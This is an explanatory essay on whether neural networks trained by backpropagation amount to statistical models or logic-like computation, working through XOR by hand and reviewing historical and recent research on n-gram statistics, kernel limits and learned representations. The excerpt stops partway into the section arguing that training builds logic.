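# Are Neural Networks Trained by Backpropagation Statistics or Logic?

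## How backpropagation works and what the question asks

An artificial neural network is a computing system in which many simple units, or artificial neurons, pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Backpropagation calculates how each strength should change to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Its use is nearly universal. According to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024), the same basic steps train simple image classifiers and large language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT.

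Researchers disagree about what this training produces. Some hold that the result is a statistical fit, a very large summary of which outputs tend to go with which inputs. Others hold that training can build a structured computation that follows rules, more like a logic circuit or a program. If a network does follow rules, it acquired them through a long series of small numerical corrections, not from a programmer. By contrast, Physics Today recounts that IBM Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was explicitly programmed with rules for processing language and reasoning.

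The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the words "statistics" and "logic", each of which stands for several claims. We can distinguish most of these claims using a network with three working units, though it takes some arithmetic.

### The change to one weight

A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum s through a fixed function. A common choice in the 1980s was the logistic sigmoid:

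f(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The unit's activity is near 0 when the sum is large and negative, 0.5 when the sum is zero, and near 1 when the sum is large and positive. Units are arranged in layers, with hidden units between the input units, which hold the data, and the output units, which give the answer. The task does not specify what the hidden units should do.

Training a neural network means lowering a number called the loss. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which made backpropagation widely known, used half the squared difference between the actual output y and the target output t, summed over output units and examples. Gradient descent changes every weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation finds that direction by using the chain rule of calculus to compute the slope of the loss with respect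 to every weight in two passes. The forward pass computes each layer's activity from the layer below. The backward pass starts from the errors at the output and computes, layer by layer, how much each unit contributed to them. Finding the slopes by nudging each weight in turn and running all the data through again would be impractical for a network with millions of weights.

For a single weight the result is short:

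change in weight = learning rate × average over examples of (error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit)

The learning rate is a constant that sets the step size. The 1986 paper sums over examples instead of averaging, which only rescales that constant. For an output unit, the error signal is (t − y) × y(1 − y), where y(1 − y) is the slope of the sigmoid. A hidden unit has no target, so the algorithm computes its error signal from those of the units it feeds. It multiplies each of those error signals by the weight of the connection, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own slope. This recursion was new, while the rest of the method resembles an older rule for networks without hidden units.

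The slope y(1 − y) is largest when y is 0.5 and almost vanishes near 0 and 1, so learning mostly alters units that are not yet clearly on or off. Gradient descent also needs a usable slope, so it cannot train a network of units that switch abruptly from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The slope of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. Gradient descent can only train smooth units, which come to behave like switches when their weights grow large.

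### XOR by hand

XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that the inputs that overlap least (00 and 11, or 01 and 10) need the same output. Networks that connect inputs straight to outputs tend to map similar inputs to similar outputs, so they cannot compute XOR, which is why it became the classic test.

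Take a network with two inputs, some hidden units and one output unit, and set the output unit's incoming weights and its bias to zero. Its sum is 0 whatever the input, so it outputs 0.5 for all four cases. The labels for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which makes the errors −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The slope at 0.5 is 0.25. For a hidden unit with activity h, the formula above becomes:

first change in the output weight = learning rate × 0.25 × average of (t − 0.5)h

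Because 0.5 is the average label, the average of (t − 0.5)h is the covariance of h with the label, the standard measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Backpropagation's first step here therefore sets each output weight in proportion to a covariance.

A raw input has a covariance of 0 with the label, because the label is 1 half the time whether the input is on or off. Any weighted sum of the two inputs also has a covariance of 0, because the covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances. A hidden unit that computes OR (on when at least one input is on) has a covariance of 0.125, which is the average of h × t (2/4) minus the product of the two separate averages (3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375). So the output weight from an OR unit starts to grow at once, while the weight on a direct connection from a raw input would stay at zero.

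For any hidden unit, with activities h00, h01, h10 and h11 on the four inputs, the covariance works out as:

(h01 + h10 − h00 − h11) / 8

This is zero for any unit that only adds up its inputs, and it grows as the unit departs from adding. A sigmoid unit with small weights does little more than add. With both incoming weights at 0.3 and no bias, its covariance with the label is about 0.0004, roughly 1/300 of the covariance for a unit that computes OR exactly. Training on XOR therefore starts slowly when the initial weights are small.

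The hidden units' own weights do not change on the first step, because their error signals pass back through output weights that are still zero. From the second step on, as long as the outputs stay near 0.5, each hidden unit's weights change in whatever direction increases the magnitude of its covariance with the label. This statistical update moves the hidden units away from adding and towards something like a gate.

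A finished network might look like the following example, whose weights were chosen by hand. One hidden unit has weights 20 and 20 and bias −10, which makes it an OR. Another has weights −20 and −20 and bias 30, which makes it a NAND, so it is on unless both inputs are on. The output unit has weights 20 and 20 on these two units and bias −30, which makes it an AND.

| Input | OR unit | NAND unit | Output |
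|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | sum −10, activity 0.00005 | sum 30, activity 1.00000 | 0.00005 |
| 01 or 10 | sum 10, activity 0.99995 | sum 10, activity 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
| 11 | sum 30, activity 1.00000 | sum −10, activity 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

We can read the network as the logical statement that at least one input is on, but not both. This reading is accurate to about one part in 20,000. Larger weights can make it as accurate as we like by bringing the activities closer to 0 and 1, though the activities never reach those values exactly.

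Training may reach a different solution, as it did in the runs that Rumelhart and colleagues describe. One of their networks had a single hidden unit plus direct connections from the inputs to the output. After 558 sweeps through the four cases, the hidden unit turned on only when both inputs were off, and it then turned the output off. The direct connections, with weights of −4.2, turned the output off when both inputs were on. This network also computes XOR, but with a different circuit, which is a part of a trained network whose units and connections together carry out an identifiable step of computation.

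Twice in hundreds of runs, training got stuck before the network learned XOR. Both times the network had two hidden units and no direct lines, the same layout as the hand-set network above. It was right on 00 and 10 but gave 0.5 for 01 and 11, and thousands of further presentations only made the weights bigger. A larger learning rate got it out. So gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a logical solution even when the layout allows one, although the authors judged such failures to be quite rare.

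### The rule, the network and the behaviour

We can describe how the XOR network learns in statistical terms and what the trained network computes in logical terms. These descriptions are compatible because they are about different things. Many arguments about neural networks go wrong by presenting a fact about training as a fact about the trained network.

The learning rule is arithmetic on averages over examples, so it is correct to call it statistical. But the rule is the same in the run that ends with a working XOR and the run that sticks at 0.5, so we can't tell from that description which of the two networks we have.

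Once trained, the network is a fixed set of weights, and someone who had only those weights could work out its output for any input. The hand-set network never saw an example. If a training run happened to end on the same nine numbers, anyone who called the trained copy "only statistics" because it came from data would have to say that two identical networks compute in different ways. One may care where a network came from, but its origin doesn't change what it computes.

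A network's behaviour, by contrast, is the output it gives for each input. The OR-NAND network and the one with a single hidden unit compute the same answers (up to rounding) in different ways, and a stored four-row table would match them both. Different circuits can compute the same function, so good behaviour alone does not reveal the circuit.

Descriptions of a network also differ in scale. A microscopic description covers single units, weights and their updates, while a macroscopic description covers what the whole network, or a large part of it, computes. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky based an account of neural networks on levels of this kind. In the XOR network the two scales are nearly the same size, so it is easy to see both at once. In a network with billions of weights, researchers have to find the macroscopic description, and there may not be a simple one.

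### What "statistics" and "logic" can mean

People who call a network statistical may mean that its training objective is statistical. The loss is an average over a sample, and lowering it fits a function to data. This is true of every network trained on examples by backpropagation, whatever the network learns, so the two sides cannot be disagreeing about it.

People who call these networks statistical may mean that the learning procedure is statistical. In the XOR example, this is exactly true of the first step, where the weight change is a covariance. On later steps the outputs are no longer constant, and each weight changes according to the average product of a unit's activity and the remaining error signal. The weights stop changing when all these averages reach zero. The claim that learning is statistical also holds for every such network.

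A stronger claim is that the weights store frequencies, or estimates of how probable each output is given the input. A table that lists how often each English word follows each other word is statistical in this sense. The XOR weights are not obviously statistical in this sense. If the training data contained the case 01 ten times as often as the others, the same nine numbers would still fit every case, and nobody could recover the ratio from them. The answer is much less clear for a language model, because text is uncertain and the model's outputs are probabilities.

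The most important claim is about how a network generalises. Here, a network generalises statistically if its output on a new input depends on how closely that input resembles the training examples and how common those examples were. We would expect such a network to make errors on rare or unfamiliar inputs, even when the correct procedure is the same as for common ones.

"Logic" is just as loose a term. In its weakest sense, it means truth-functional gates such as AND, OR and NAND, whose output depends only on which inputs are true. The XOR network meets this standard. But the standard is low, because one can also build a lookup table from gates, with one AND for each row that should give a 1 and an OR to combine them. A circuit of gates may simply store the answer to every case it can handle, so finding gates in a network is not enough to show that it has learned a rule in any interesting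 sense.

Rules over variables are more demanding because they must apply in the same way to anything that can fill the variable. "A string is symmetric if it reads the same in both directions" applies to any string, and "your mother's sister is your aunt" applies to any person, including people one has never heard of. Logic-like computation means processing that applies the same rule to every input of the right form, however often that input occurred in training. The XOR network does not test for this. It has two fixed input lines and therefore four possible inputs, all of which are used in training, so there are no new inputs on which the rule and a lookup table could give different answers.

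Parity, which extends XOR to longer strings, comes a little closer to a rule. The output is 1 when the number of ones is odd. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on strings of two to eight bits, and the hidden units came to work as a counter. In the basic scheme, one unit comes on if at least one input is on, the next if at least two are, and so on, with alternating positive and negative weights to the output. Only the number of inputs that were on mattered, not which ones, as a rule for parity requires. But a network with four input lines implements the rule for four-bit strings and cannot accept a fifth bit.

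Deductive inference means moving from premises to a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, because of their form. For example, "B" follows from "A or B" and "not A". People often mean this kind of inference when they ask whether a language model "can do logic". A circuit of gates evaluates a formula for given inputs but does not derive one formula from others, so a network could consist entirely of gates without performing deductive inference. It could also follow a rule over variables perfectly well without doing so.

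Most of these claims are compatible. A network with a statistical objective and learning procedure can end up as a set of logic gates, as the XOR example shows. But statistical generalisation conflicts with rules over variables, because a network cannot apply one rule equally to a set of inputs and also give outputs that depend on how familiar each input is. The two views predict different errors, so experiments can distinguish between them.

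### Where the two vocabularies came from

Both descriptions are older than backpropagation, and the people who proposed them were looking at different things. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the fact that a nerve cell either fires or does not, so its firing can stand for a proposition that is true or false. They showed that every network without loops corresponds to a logical expression, and that one can build a network for any expression of a certain class using OR, AND, AND-NOT and a unit delay.

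Their worked example is an illusion of touch. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while longer contact feels cold. They wrote this as two formulas, then drew a network that implements them. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at each of the last two steps.

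McCulloch and Pitts deliberately left learning out of this picture by assuming that the structure of the network does not change with time. They replaced networks that do learn with imaginary ones that had fixed connections and equivalent behaviour, and added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They offered the logic as a correct description of what a network does once its wiring is given, and they did not think it excluded statistics. *McCulloch Pitts 1943 paper* (2024), an online reading list, pairs their article with a three-page companion from the same year, *A Statistical Consequence of the Logical Calculus of Nervous Nets*, which they wrote with H. D. Landahl.

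Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, argued the other side more combatively. He thought the logical models of his day were devices built to run particular algorithms, and that no refinement of them would account for biological intelligence. He argued that real nervous systems are largely random in their initial wiring and differ from one animal to the next. A theorist who knows only the general organisation of such a system cannot write down its logical formula, but can say how likely a cell is to respond to two different stimuli. Rosenblatt therefore chose "probability theory rather than symbolic logic". In his perceptron, a model of learning to recognise patterns, random connections ran from a sort of retina to a layer of association cells, and experience changed only how strongly those cells drove the responses.

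He built the statistical theory and was frank about its limits. The perceptron could learn to name the colour of a stimulus on the left and the shape of one on the right. An instruction such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too hard because it requires recognising a relation between stimuli. He thought statistical separability, his term for the principle behind the machine, was not enough for that kind of abstraction, and he expected that a more advanced principle would be needed. Critics of neural networks have made a similar complaint ever since.

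Rosenblatt's machine had no good way of training its middle layer. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed what such networks cannot do without suitable hidden units, using parity as one of their main examples. Backpropagation provided a way to train those units. Paul Werbos had worked out the method in the 1970s, and Rumelhart and colleagues credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independently discovering variants. Their own short 1986 paper added a demonstration that hidden units trained only to reduce error come to represent useful features of a task.

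One of its two main examples is detecting mirror symmetry in a string of six bits. As with XOR, no single input bit gives any evidence about the answer. After 1,425 sweeps through all 64 strings, a network with two hidden units had found a solution that the researchers called elegant. Each hidden unit gives every bit on one side of the centre a weight, and gives the mirror-image bit the same weight with the opposite sign. The weights on each side have sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, so the weighted sum of the bits is zero only when the string is symmetric. In that case both hidden units stay off and the output comes on. This solution can be stated as a short algorithm, which nobody programmed into the network. But the network had trained on every possible string, so this example, like XOR, doesn't test whether a network can generalise to new inputs.

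The other example uses two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, written out as 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer", with a separate input unit for each person. After training on 100 of the facts, the network got the remaining four right. In the layer that encoded people, one hidden unit had come to separate English from Italian, another marked the generation, and another the branch of the family. None of this was explicit in the input. These units could be read as variables, since a rule about aunts would use generation and branch. The paper's explanation points more towards generalisation by resemblance, with training having built the notion of resemblance. Each English person had ended up with an internal representation very similar to that of their Italian counterpart, so what the network learned about one tree tended to carry over to the other. Four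 held-out facts are too few to decide between these readings.

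## The case that a trained network is a statistical model

The family-tree network appeared to generalise by resemblance, as many statistical methods do when they predict a new case from similar old ones. On the statistical view, neural networks do the same thing more flexibly. The argument for this view draws on the mathematics of the loss and on experiments about what networks learn from their data, and in what order.

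### The loss as a likelihood

Rumelhart and colleagues used squared error, but modern classifiers and language models usually minimise cross-entropy. Such a network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the answer that occurred. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

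Minimising this loss is the same thing as maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting statistical models. Write q(y | x) for the probability that the network gives to answer y on input x. If the examples are independent, the probability of all the observed answers together is a product:

q(y1 | x1) × q(y2 | x2) × … × q(yn | xn)

Maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which weights are best. Flipping the sign and dividing by n gives the average cross-entropy. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The product is then the probability of the whole text, so the argument holds without assuming that the tokens are independent.

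We can also work out what a perfect fit would be. Let p(y | x) be the true probability of each answer. For a given input, the expected loss is −Σ p log q, summed over the answers. Since log q = log p − log(p/q), it splits into two parts:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, −Σ p log(q/p). Because log z is at most z − 1, Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is at most zero, so the divergence is never negative. It equals zero only when q and p agree on every answer. Expected cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the network reproduces the true conditional probabilities.

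Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that predicts 70/30 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, which equals the entropy. The average loss is 1.00 bits for a model that predicts 50/50 and 1.10 bits for an overconfident one that predicts 90/10.

Minimizing squared error gives a similar result. At a given input, the expected squared error is the variance of the target plus the squared difference between the output and the average target, so it is lowest when the output equals that average. When the targets are 0 and 1, the average is the probability that the target is 1.

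The derivation above concerns an average over every case that could arise, but training has only a sample. A model reaches the lowest possible loss on the sample by repeating the sample's own frequencies. After a stretch of text C, it gives each token a probability equal to the number of times that token followed C, divided by the number of times C occurred. If C never occurred, the loss on the sample does not directly constrain the prediction. Most long stretches of text are new, so much of what a language model does depends on how training shapes its predictions for text outside the sample, which the derivation does not cover.

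### One unit as a logistic regression

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, is a network with a single sigmoid unit. Training it with cross-entropy gives an even simpler update than the one for squared error, because the slope y(1 − y) cancels out:

change in weight = learning rate × average of (t − y) × input

Here the weights store frequencies. If 80 of 100 patients with a symptom are ill, and 20 of 100 without it are ill, the best-fitting bias is −1.39, the logarithm of the odds of illness without the symptom (20 to 80). The best-fitting weight on the symptom is 2.77, which brings the sum to +1.39, the logarithm of the odds with the symptom (80 to 20). These two numbers are enough to recover both illness rates exactly.

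The updates stop when the average of (t − y) × input is zero for every input. The predicted probabilities for the training patients with the symptom then average to the observed rate among them. The last layer of a deep classifier meets the same condition at a minimum of its cross-entropy, with hidden units in place of raw inputs. So a deep classifier is a logistic regression (or its multiclass version) on features learned in training.

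Statisticians recognised early that neural networks resemble statistical models. The econometrician Halbert White described the resemblance in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (1989), and Bing Cheng and Michael Titterington explained it to statisticians in their review *Neural Networks* (1994). *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on Windows on Theory, recalls a tongue-in-cheek glossary from the 1990s in which Rob Tibshirani paired neural-network terms with their statistical equivalents. But we need experiments to learn which features the hidden units compute, because the shared concepts don't tell us.

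### Simple statistics first

One can describe a dataset by its averages, then by how pairs of quantities vary together, then by patterns that involve three or more quantities at once. Statisticians call these moments of increasing order. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks learn to use them in roughly this order. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of examples.)

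They worked the idea out for a single sigmoid unit that has to separate two classes of points. Its weights first turn towards the difference between the two class averages, then towards Fisher's linear discriminant, a textbook classifier that also corrects for how the inputs vary together within each class. Later, fourth-order statistics push the weights towards the best possible boundary. The boundary is a straight line throughout, so the unit doesn't compute a more complex kind of function as it learns. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), by contrast, deep networks start out as essentially linear classifiers and become more complex later.

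Refinetti and colleagues tested deep networks using imitation datasets, or "clones," of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest clone kept only the average image of each class and the way pairs of pixel values varied together. Two more realistic clones came from image-generating networks. The researchers trained copies of the same image classifier, with the same starting weights, on each clone and on CIFAR10 itself, then tested every copy on real photographs. The copy trained on the crudest clone was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps. The copies trained on the other two clones matched the accuracy of the one trained on real photographs for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

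Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on edited ones. If a network relies only on averages and pairwise statistics, giving a picture of a truck the averages and pairwise statistics of birds should make the network classify it as a bird. After 1,024 training steps, one type of network put over 40% of such images in the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with 10% for random guessing. By the end of training the effect had faded, often to below the guessing rate. The team also generated images that matched a class's averages and pairwise statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. The CIFAR10 versions looked nothing like aeroplanes or cats to a human, but networks early in training assigned many of them to the class whose statistics they matched.

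Networks trained on text show the same order. Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens, are the moments of text when each token has its own input unit. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and snapshots saved throughout training. The test text was nonsense generated to match real text in its frequencies of single tokens, or of adjacent pairs, but with no other structure. The models' loss on it reached a low point after 64 to 256 steps, rose until about step 1,024 and then, in the larger models, fell again. The rise makes sense if the models had started to predict longer-range structure that the nonsense lacked. The researchers suggest that the loss fell again because the models had become able to learn the frequencies from the passage they were given, though they call their evidence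 for this correlational.

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) separates the two kinds of information more cleanly by splitting images into waves. For textures that look much the same everywhere, the sizes of the waves (amplitudes) fix all the pairwise correlations, and the waves' alignment (phase) carries the higher-order ones, including edges. Ricci, Merger and Goldt trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then swapped the phases between the two classes in the test set. Early in training, the swap made little difference to accuracy. Later it lowered accuracy, which means that the network had begun to use the phases.

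They also proved how hard the later stage can be. If the N pixels of an image are uncorrelated and only the phases distinguish the classes, a single unit needs more than about N³ examples to start learning, so doubling the pixels requires eight times as many examples. Real images have strong pairwise correlations, with more power in the broad waves than in the fine ones. Ricci and colleagues found that these correlations make learning the phases much faster, even where the amplitudes don't help tell the classes apart.

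These results fit an argument by the philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025) in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. Classical learning theory tries to bound a model's errors for any distribution of data, but those bounds are useless for very flexible networks. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks generalise because real images have a particular structure. Brightness changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, at every scale. On their account, networks use the resulting high-order correlations, and learning may fail on data without them.

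The evidence for the early part of training is good, and comes from several laboratories and from both images and text. The later part is harder to use as evidence for the statistical view, because "higher-order statistics" eventually covers everything. In XOR, with on written as +1 and off as −1 throughout, the label equals minus the product of the two inputs, which is a third-order correlation of the greatest possible strength. Parity on n bits is likewise a correlation among the label and all n inputs, and no smaller group of these variables is correlated. A network that has learned such a correlation has learned the rule. So experiments that show a network learning correlations of ever higher order can't show that what it learns remains statistical rather than logical.

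### Counting word sequences

A more concrete proposal for language models is that they may predict the next token from how often each candidate followed similar text in training. The phrase "stochastic parrots" is based on a similar idea. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how far this idea explains the predictions of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. He trained one with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and compared its predictions with counts from the same stories.

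Each of Nguyen's rules uses up to seven preceding tokens. It can keep a token, ignore it, or treat it as a blank that any token can fill. After "Roxy loved to", for example, one rule counts what followed "loved to" wherever some token came before it in the training data. At each position in 100 new stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether both gave the same most likely next token. The table gives the agreement in per cent.

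| Tokens of context allowed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all rules, chosen afterwards | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Best unbroken sequence, chosen afterwards | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Longest sequence found in training, fixed in advance | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

The top figure rises to 79% with a slightly different measure of closeness, and is 68% for a larger transformer on Wikipedia. Nguyen chose each rule from a list of several hundred after seeing the transformer's answer, so these numbers don't show that counting explains three-quarters of what a language model does, though people quote them that way. The method in the bottom row could be run without the transformer, and it agrees with the transformer 57% of the time. The second row uses the same kind of sequence and gains nine points only because Nguyen chose the length afterwards. Nguyen says that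 his rules describe the predictions but do not explain them, because the method doesn't account for why different rules fit in different places. Most of the interesting computation may happen in determining which rule fits.

Other results in his study support the statistical view better. During training, the transformer's predictions first moved closer to those of rules with short contexts, then moved away from them while continuing to approach those of rules with six or seven tokens. He also trained five copies that differed only in the order of the data. Where the copies agreed, their predictions tended to match a counting rule, even for rare contexts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites eleven studies, including Nguyen's, that found that language models' probabilities correlate highly with n-gram probabilities, especially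 early in training.

*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024), however, reports that transformers do worse than counting methods when the next-symbol probabilities are arbitrary. A table of counts is the right answer to that task, so the result suggests that transformers are not simply tables of counts. Earlier work had proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. Training seems to favour patterns with some regularity.

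*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a preference in a model trained on an artificial language. The language's words belong to categories and subcategories, and a certain type of opening is always followed by words from one subcategory of a category called Q. Partway through training, the model ranked some words from Q's other subcategories above some words that had followed that opening in the training data. It never did this with words from other categories. Neither group of words had followed that opening in the training data, so a table of counts would give both zero. The model was generalising by category, which is still statistics, but over something more abstract than words.

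The late improvement of the larger Pythia models on nonsense text is yet another case. A model that estimates frequencies from the passage it is reading needs a procedure for counting, and the result depends on that passage. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies this ability in isolation. It identifies counting over too short a context as a near-stationary point of training, where the loss is almost flat and gradient descent slows down. The ability estimates a statistical quantity, but a model could not gain it by storing word frequencies in its weights.

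### Predictions as comparisons with training examples

None of these experiments proves that networks generalise by resemblance. A line of mathematics comes closer, and it starts from the weight update itself. Let f(x) be the output of a network with one output, trained with squared error. A training example x_i with target t_i changes the weights in proportion to its error, t_i − f(x_i), times the gradient of f(x_i), which is the list of slopes of the output with respect to every weight. This change also alters the output on any other input x:

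change in f(x) ≈ learning rate × sum over examples of (t_i − f(x_i)) × K(x, x_i)

K(x, x_i) is the dot product of the two gradients. It is large when changing the same weights has a similar effect on the output for both inputs, so it works as a measure of similarity. For a single linear unit, it is the dot product of the inputs themselves.

If K stays the same throughout training, we can add up all the steps, and the final output is the initial output plus a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples. Statisticians call this a kernel method. It generalises by resemblance to the training examples, which is the disputed sense of "statistical".

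K does stay the same in the limit of infinitely wide layers, if the initial weights are scaled in the usual way. Arthur Jacot and colleagues published this result in 2018, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains it. Each weight moves so little during training that the gradients hardly change, although the output changes a great deal. If the network is trained with squared error and small steps, it ends up as a form of kernel regression, and one can calculate its expected errors. Pedro Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) extended the idea by averaging K over the path the weights take in training.

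The hidden units of useful networks, however, usually change during training. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. Multiplying the learner's output by 30 makes training "lazy", meaning that the loss falls while the weights barely move. Multiplying it by 0.1 instead makes training "rich", and the hidden units' weights grow and gather around the directions that the three units use. The fixed-kernel account fits only the lazy version. It also tends to overestimate how many examples a network needs, because it leaves out feature learning. It is still relevant to practice, since recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a smaller dataset, is nearly lazy.

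Domingos's version still holds when the hidden units change, but it is much less convincing. The weight on each training example then also depends on the new input, which an ordinary kernel method does not allow. Worse, the similarity measure is itself learned. In a network that has learned parity, two strings may count as similar because both have an odd number of ones. The network would then be comparing new strings with old ones, but using a measure that already contains the parity rule.

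### Association in the training, not the result

In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) defends a version of the statistical view that applies to learning but not to the trained network. Associationism is the old idea that learning consists of forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. Rothschild argues that modern AI gives it modest support. His main evidence is that one method, learning to predict a known target and correcting the error in small steps, is used in systems that look very different. A language model predicts missing words, and an image generator predicts the noise that its trainers added to a picture. A game-playing program predicts how promising a position will turn out to be, using its own later estimates as targets.

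He points out that associationists had claimed both features of this method, a single mechanism for many domains and gradual correction of errors. In 1988 the psychologist Robert Rescorla noted that a learning rule for neural networks was nearly identical to his own theory of conditioning in animals. The success of these networks also weakens the old objection that associative learning is too feeble to produce complex abilities. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn complained in 1988 that connectionism treats learning as a sort of statistical modelling, which they considered a serious limitation.

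Rothschild doesn't extend the claim to everything else in these systems. Image networks process every small patch of a picture the same way because engineers built them to, and transformers have an elaborate structure that no associationist proposed. He also separates slow learning during training from fast processing afterwards, and says the trained system "is not itself associationist". So his argument supports the claim that the learning procedure is statistical, which was never in much doubt, and explains why that matters. It doesn't support the view that a finished language model only associates words.

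### When a rule produced the data

The likelihood argument also covers the case where a rule g determines every answer, so that the true probability of g(x) is 1. The entropy is then zero, and so is the lowest possible expected cross-entropy. A network reaches that minimum only by giving all the probability to g(x) on every input that can occur, so the best statistical model of the data is the rule itself.

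There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A network trained on the sums of 2,000 of these pairs can bring its loss to nearly zero either by memorising the 2,000 answers or by learning to add. The training loss is the same either way, and the difference shows only on the remaining 8,000 pairs. Saying that the network minimises cross-entropy therefore describes the goal of training, but not how the network reaches it or whether it will.

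Networks can fail to learn even a simple rule. Rothschild notes that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them, even with plenty of data.

### Fitting a model or teaching a skill

In his essay for Windows on Theory, Barak grants that the mathematics and code of deep learning are almost identical to those of statistical model fitting, but he thinks the resemblance is misleading. He argues that deep learning is more like a student practising mathematics, who benefits from varied exercises, has moments when an idea clicks, and acquires a skill that is useful for other problems. When a statistician fits a model, by contrast, extra data from a different source can make things worse, returns diminish steadily, and the result is an estimate of one particular quantity.

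His best example is training in two stages. A network first learns from unlabelled images, for instance by filling in missing parts. Engineers then freeze it and use labelled images to fit a simple linear classifier to its hidden units. This second stage is ordinary statistics, much like the logistic regression with two illness rates, but the first stage produces internal representations that work for many tasks nobody specified. He adds that joining the early layers of a network trained without labels to the late layers of one trained with them loses little accuracy, which suggests that the two networks learned similar representations.

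A failed prediction from 1992 also supports Barak. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat classed neural networks with other flexible statistical methods and concluded, by standard statistical reasoning, that the networks would fail at hard problems of perception unless designers built in the important properties by hand. Some of Barak's other evidence is weaker. His example of abilities that appear suddenly as models grow rests on only three sizes of one language model, as he admits, and the comparison with a student is a metaphor that yields few exact predictions.

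In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that established theories of generalisation can account for the behaviour people most often cite as proof that deep learning breaks the rules of statistics. Networks can fit pure noise and still generalise well on real data, and adding weights can reduce errors even when a network already has more than enough to fit every example. Wilson argues that much simpler models do these things too. He thinks the key is to allow a very flexible set of functions while preferring the simpler ones among those that fit. The kernel results support him to some extent. Simon and colleagues report that networks in the lazy regime, which amount to a kind of regression, also improve again as they grow past the point of fitting all their data.

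Wilson and Barak disagree less than their titles suggest. Wilson is right that surplus weights don't put neural networks outside statistics, but Barak had set that argument aside as inessential and based his case on representations. Wilson also lists representation learning among the things that make deep networks relatively distinctive. In Barak's two-stage example, everyone would call the linear classifier at the end statistics. But the classifier works because of what the earlier layers compute, and one could know the loss, the data and the learning rule without knowing what those layers compute.

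## The case that training builds logic

The logical view is a claim about what the inner layers of a trained network compute. Its supporters cite proofs that networks can carry out exact procedures, and trained networks in which researchers have found and checked such a procedure. The proofs cover networks of any size, but the most complete findings come from very small ones.

### What networks can express

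Units with large weights act as threshold gates, which turn on when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a fixed level. AND, OR and NOT are threshold gates, so enough units can compute any true-or-false function of a fixed number of inputs, including XOR. A single threshold gate can also take a majority vote over n inputs, while a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers needs a number of gates that grows faster than any power of n to do the same.

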